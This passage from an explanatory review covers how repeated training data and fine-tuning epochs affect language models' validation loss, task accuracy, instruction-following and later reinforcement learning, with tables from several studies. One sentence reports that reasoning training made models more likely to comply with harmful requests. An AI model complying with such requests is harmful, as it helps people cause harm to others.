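The model always had to predict the original tokens, so random replacement damaged the inputs but not the labels. Random replacement worked better than blank markers, perhaps because the model has to identify the wrong words itself. Moving a middle passage to the end lowered the minimum somewhat but did not delay overfitting.

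Some combinations worked badly. Replacing 15% of the tokens and sometimes predicting further ahead each helped on their own, but together they gave a loss of 3.995, hardly better than making no change. The best combination replaced only 5% of the tokens, read half of the sequences backwards and sometimes predicted further ahead. Its loss reached 3.805 at epoch 68, so the text was still useful after 60 epochs, whereas without these changes it had stopped being useful after 16.

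After a final stage with a falling learning rate, the best combination raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 41.0% to 42.9%. Predicting further ahead on its own gave 43.3%, despite a higher loss. Chen and colleagues consider accuracy too noisy at this size to rank the methods, so the experiment is much better evidence about validation loss than about the model's abilities.

### What is unknown about the largest models

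These experiments, apart from those of Muennighoff and colleagues, mostly used models with up to about 1.5 billion parameters. Lovelace and colleagues fitted their formula to models with up to 1 billion parameters and up to 16 epochs, and checked it with a few models of up to 5 billion. They say they cannot confirm that the fitted exponents hold at the sizes leading developers use.

Even without repeated text, the Chinchilla formula predicts larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute from the original runs grows, although it describes the original runs well, according to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026).

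The two versions of the overfitting penalty show how uncertain the effect of repeated text is. For a model with 250 million parameters that reads 200 million unique tokens eight times, the simple version predicts a penalty of 0.20 nats and the flexible one predicts 0.14. If both the model and the text are a thousand times larger, the simple version still predicts 0.20, because it depends only on the ratio of parameters to tokens. The flexible version predicts 4.0, which is hardly believable and exceeds the entire loss of the small models in the test on 250 million tokens. With the constants for strong weight decay, the flexible version predicts a slightly lower penalty at the larger scale than at the smaller one. None of these studies includes a run large enough to tell which prediction is closest.

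## Fine-tuning, where validation loss and task performance diverge

A pretrained language model continues text, but most people want it to answer questions or follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses. The loss is the same cross-entropy as in pretraining, but computed only on the response tokens.

A typical fine-tuning dataset has only thousands of demonstrations, which is small enough to train on for many epochs, but the validation loss soon starts to rise. This loss is computed from the probability that the model gives to held-out demonstrations. The answers that the model writes, which are what users see, can keep improving while the loss rises.

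*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is an early report of this divergence. The OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs on about 13,000 prompts. The model overfitted on validation loss after one epoch, but further epochs improved both human ratings and the scores from a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people prefer. The team therefore used the reward model's scores on validation prompts to choose the final model.

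The reward model overfitted in a more ordinary way. People ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and every pair of answers gave one training comparison. With nine answers, each answer appeared in eight comparisons, so the model overfitted in a single pass over the shuffled comparisons. Putting all the comparisons for a prompt into the same update stopped the overfitting and improved both validation loss and accuracy. The two measures improved together because the reward model's task was to predict the labels themselves.

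### Why the loss can rise while the answers improve

A demonstration is only one of many good answers. Suppose a model writes a good answer 60% of the time and gives the demonstration's exact wording a probability of 0.03, for a loss of 3.5. After more training, it writes a good answer 90% of the time but mostly uses a different wording, so the demonstration's probability falls to 0.002 and the loss rises to 6.2.

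A model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on which option it gives the highest probability. If the loss on the right option rises from 2.0 to 2.5 while the loss on the most probable wrong option rises from 1.9 to 3.0, the model goes from a wrong answer to a right one. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) observed this pattern in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* when they pretrained ordinary language models on repeated text. After the validation loss started to rise, the gap in loss between right and wrong options kept widening and test accuracy kept improving.

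The validation loss also doesn't capture a difficulty specific to long answers. During validation, the model predicts each token from the demonstration's earlier tokens, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes or end its own answer. Predicting where the answer should end barely affects the average loss. If the probability of the end marker rises from 0.01 to 0.9 in a response of 10,000 tokens, the average loss per token falls by only 0.00045.

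### A few demonstrations repeated many times

Long responses are common in training for reasoning, where each demonstration includes a chain of thought, the written working that leads to an answer. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, asked whether it is better to train once on many such demonstrations or repeatedly on a few. They trained three pretrained models for 51,200 updates, with one demonstration per update, and varied only the number of different demonstrations. The table gives average accuracy on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

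| Epochs | Demonstrations | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

For Olmo3-7B, training for 32 epochs on 1,600 demonstrations gave more than twice the accuracy of one epoch on 51,200, although the loss on held-out demonstrations rose substantially. But too many epochs can reduce accuracy, as with Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy peaked after eight epochs and had fallen by more than half by 128.

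Much of the improvement came from finishing. Olmo3-7B completed only 24% of its answers after one epoch and 89% after 32. The rest ran into a limit of 30,000 tokens, three times the length of the longest demonstration. Kopiczko and colleagues also give a breakdown for this model on GPQA:

| Epochs | Answers finished | Correct, out of all answers | Correct, out of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
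| 1 | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

The one-epoch model scored below the 25% expected from guessing because it left many answers unfinished, and those count as wrong. Its finished answers were right about as often as those of the 16-epoch model, so the 16-epoch model's gain on this test came almost entirely from finishing more answers. However, the one-epoch model may have finished mainly the easier questions, in which case reasoning also improved somewhat with more training, and this comparison doesn't show it.

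The experiment held the number of updates fixed, so it compares ways to use a given amount of training and does not show that extra demonstrations are useless. In a separate test, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the demonstrations, and four times as many updates raised the best share of problems solved in at least one attempt from 55.0% to 66.6%. When a weaker model wrote them, the same increase in updates lowered that share from 54.0% to 49.5%. Kopiczko and colleagues tuned the learning rate on the one-epoch run and used it for every other run, which if anything favoured training once on many demonstrations.

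Kopiczko and colleagues also trained Olmo3-7B on demonstrations that reached a wrong final answer. After 16 epochs, it did slightly better than a model trained on correct demonstrations on GPQA and one year of AIME, and slightly worse on the other year. This suggests the model was learning how to set out and conclude a long argument more than it was learning facts. They similarly suggest that repetition draws out abilities the pretrained model already has, but they leave the cause as an open problem.

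The proposed stopping signal is the share of response tokens in the training data on which the model's top prediction matches the demonstration. Task accuracy stopped improving once this share approached 100%, but the signal is only approximate. Qwen3-4B did best at 96.1%, and its accuracy had fallen by 3.4 points by 99.9%.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found the same advantage when they trained a larger model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics for 640 updates. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a limit on length.

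| Demonstrations | Batch size | Epochs | AIME 2024 | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | – | – | 14.7% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| 20,000 | 32 | 1 | 48.0% | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| 2,500 | 32 | 8 | 61.7% | 59.9% | 63.4% |
| 20,000 | 256 | 8 | 66.0% | 63.3% | 68.9% |

Eight passes over 2,500 demonstrations did better than one pass over 20,000, but eight passes over all 20,000 did best. That last run processed eight times as much text as either of the others, so it took considerably more compute.

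Scores outside mathematics often fell early in training and later rose above their starting level. Someone who stopped training at the first decline would have concluded that training on mathematics harms other abilities. Ren and colleagues saw clear overfitting when they trained for 16 epochs at twice the usual learning rate and never reduced it. Under those settings, even the mathematics scores fell. Reasoning training also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

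### Repeated passes over customer data

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), of the company Baseten, reached a less favourable conclusion about repetition in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned models on four customers' tasks, with 5,000 examples each, in separate runs of one, two, four and eight epochs. In every case, validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose, by 40–120% on the harder tasks.

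Task quality, as graded by another language model, did not worsen as the validation loss rose. The paper is inconsistent about whether it improved. In one passage the score holds or rises through eight epochs, but in the summary it stops improving after about two. The safest reading is that the extra epochs had little effect on task quality.

General instruction-following declined more. When the researchers fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a customer-support task, its IFEval score fell from 0.78 to 0.73 after two epochs and to 0.34 after eight. Scores fell with more epochs in about half of the cases, most steeply on tasks that rely heavily on instructions. Repeating the data may not be the only cause. In one eight-epoch run on the support data, keeping the learning rate constant gave almost the same validation loss as lowering it gradually, but an IFEval score of 0.15 instead of 0.39.

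O'Neill and colleagues recommend training on new examples rather than making more passes over the same ones. For instance, replacing a second pass over 5,000 examples with 5,000 new ones lowered the validation loss. That result is limited evidence for the recommendation, because their epoch experiment shows that validation loss is a poor guide to task quality when the number of passes changes. Validation loss was more reliable for comparing learning rates and batch sizes in one-epoch runs, where answers generally received better grades when the loss was lower.

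The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Kopiczko and colleagues | O'Neill and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | reasoning of up to 10,000 tokens | outputs revised until they passed the customer's evaluation |
| Held fixed as epochs increase | number of updates | number of examples |
| Measure of the task | correct final answers | grades from a language model |
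| Measure of general ability | MMLU, a knowledge test | IFEval |

A model learning to finish a 10,000-token argument can still gain from an eighth epoch, but one trained on a well-specified customer task may have learned nearly everything useful by the second. In the Baseten study, eight epochs also meant eight times as many updates, which gave the model more opportunity to drift from its starting point. Kopiczko and colleagues found that, for the same number of updates, repeating data lowered MMLU scores less than using new data. They scored MMLU from the probabilities of the answer options, so the scores would not show whether a model had stopped following formatting instructions.

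The starting model matters too. The untuned 8-billion-parameter model in the Baseten study scored 0.78 on IFEval, while the pretrained model of the same size used by Ren and colleagues scored about 0.55, so the latter's score had less room to fall. The Baseten training examples had been revised to satisfy the same evaluation used for grading, so the grades measure how well a model meets the customer's specification but are not an independent test of quality.

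### Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

Many models go through reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that the fine-tuned checkpoint with the highest score usually did not lead to the best final model. More epochs of fine-tuning steadily raised scores, but the validation loss also rose and the later gains from reinforcement learning shrank. The validation loss was therefore still informative, since a high value predicted that reinforcement learning would add little.

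*EvoLM* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a model with 1 billion parameters. Scores on the type of problem it was trained on levelled off at about eight epochs over 100,000 examples, and reinforcement learning then added less because the model already scored well and had less room to improve. The gains from reinforcement learning also shrank when the model saw more examples once each, so the effect does not require repetition.

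Loss of variety in the model's answers could be another reason. Reinforcement learning strengthens good answers among those the model produces, so it can do little with problems the model gets wrong on every attempt. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, going from 16 to 32 epochs lowered Qwen3-8B's average accuracy by only 1.4 points, but the share of problems it solved at least once fell from 70.9% to 61.6%. Olmo3-7B did not show this drop, so repetition does not always come with a loss of variety.

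### Pretraining for too long before fine-tuning

Longer pretraining can also make a model harder to fine-tune. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The pretrained model kept improving as training continued. After instruction tuning, however, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction-following than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. Springer and colleagues call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

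In OLMo-1B, the decline appeared beyond 2.5 trillion tokens. OLMo-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion, but this does not establish that larger models avoid it. By the end, OLMo-7B had been trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 2,500 for OLMo-1B when its decline began.

Springer and colleagues explain the decline by progressive sensitivity, meaning that the same change to the weights does more damage after longer pretraining. They demonstrated it by adding random noise to the weights of small models, and proved a version for a two-layer linear network that learns features in order of strength. If σ is the strength of the next feature, d the width of the network and γ² the variance of the noise, learning that feature changes the expected loss after the noise by about

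(2dγ² − σ)σ

Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but noise in the weights raises it by 2dγ²σ. The noise has this effect because the network stores the feature as a product of two weights, and each weight multiplies the noise in the other. If 2dγ² is 0.5, a feature of strength 1 gives a net decrease in loss of 0.5, but one of strength 0.2 gives a net increase of 0.06. Pretraining reaches the weak features last, so beyond some point, more pretraining makes the altered model worse.

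A smaller learning rate during fine-tuning reduces the damage, but it can keep the model from learning the new task. Springer and colleagues point out that the OLMo results are confounded because the checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had trained both for longer and at lower rates.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) argues that the falling learning rate is a large part of the cause. Gradient descent with learning rate η becomes unstable where the curvature of the loss exceeds 2/η, so lowering η lets training enter sharper regions. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant and surged when it began to fall. The damage from later fine-tuning increased at the same point.

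This timing is good evidence, although Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove causation, and most of their models had only 1 to 3 billion parameters. Longer pretraining probably also increases sensitivity. In controlled experiments by Springer and colleagues, models trained on more tokens were more sensitive even though every model finished with a learning rate of zero. These models had at most 90 million parameters, so we do not know which cause matters more in large models.

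Rofin and colleagues also found that, among fine-tuned models with the same training loss, those trained with a higher learning rate had lost more of their general ability.

The damage also depends on how abruptly fine-tuning begins. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, returned to the OLMo-1B checkpoints and replaced the sudden change of training data with a gradual one. At the start of fine-tuning, they minimised

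(1 − α) × pretraining loss + α × fine-tuning loss

and raised α steadily from 0 to 1, after which training continued on the fine-tuning loss alone. This reduced the harm from long pretraining, so a checkpoint that does badly after ordinary fine-tuning may still be usable with a gentler transition.
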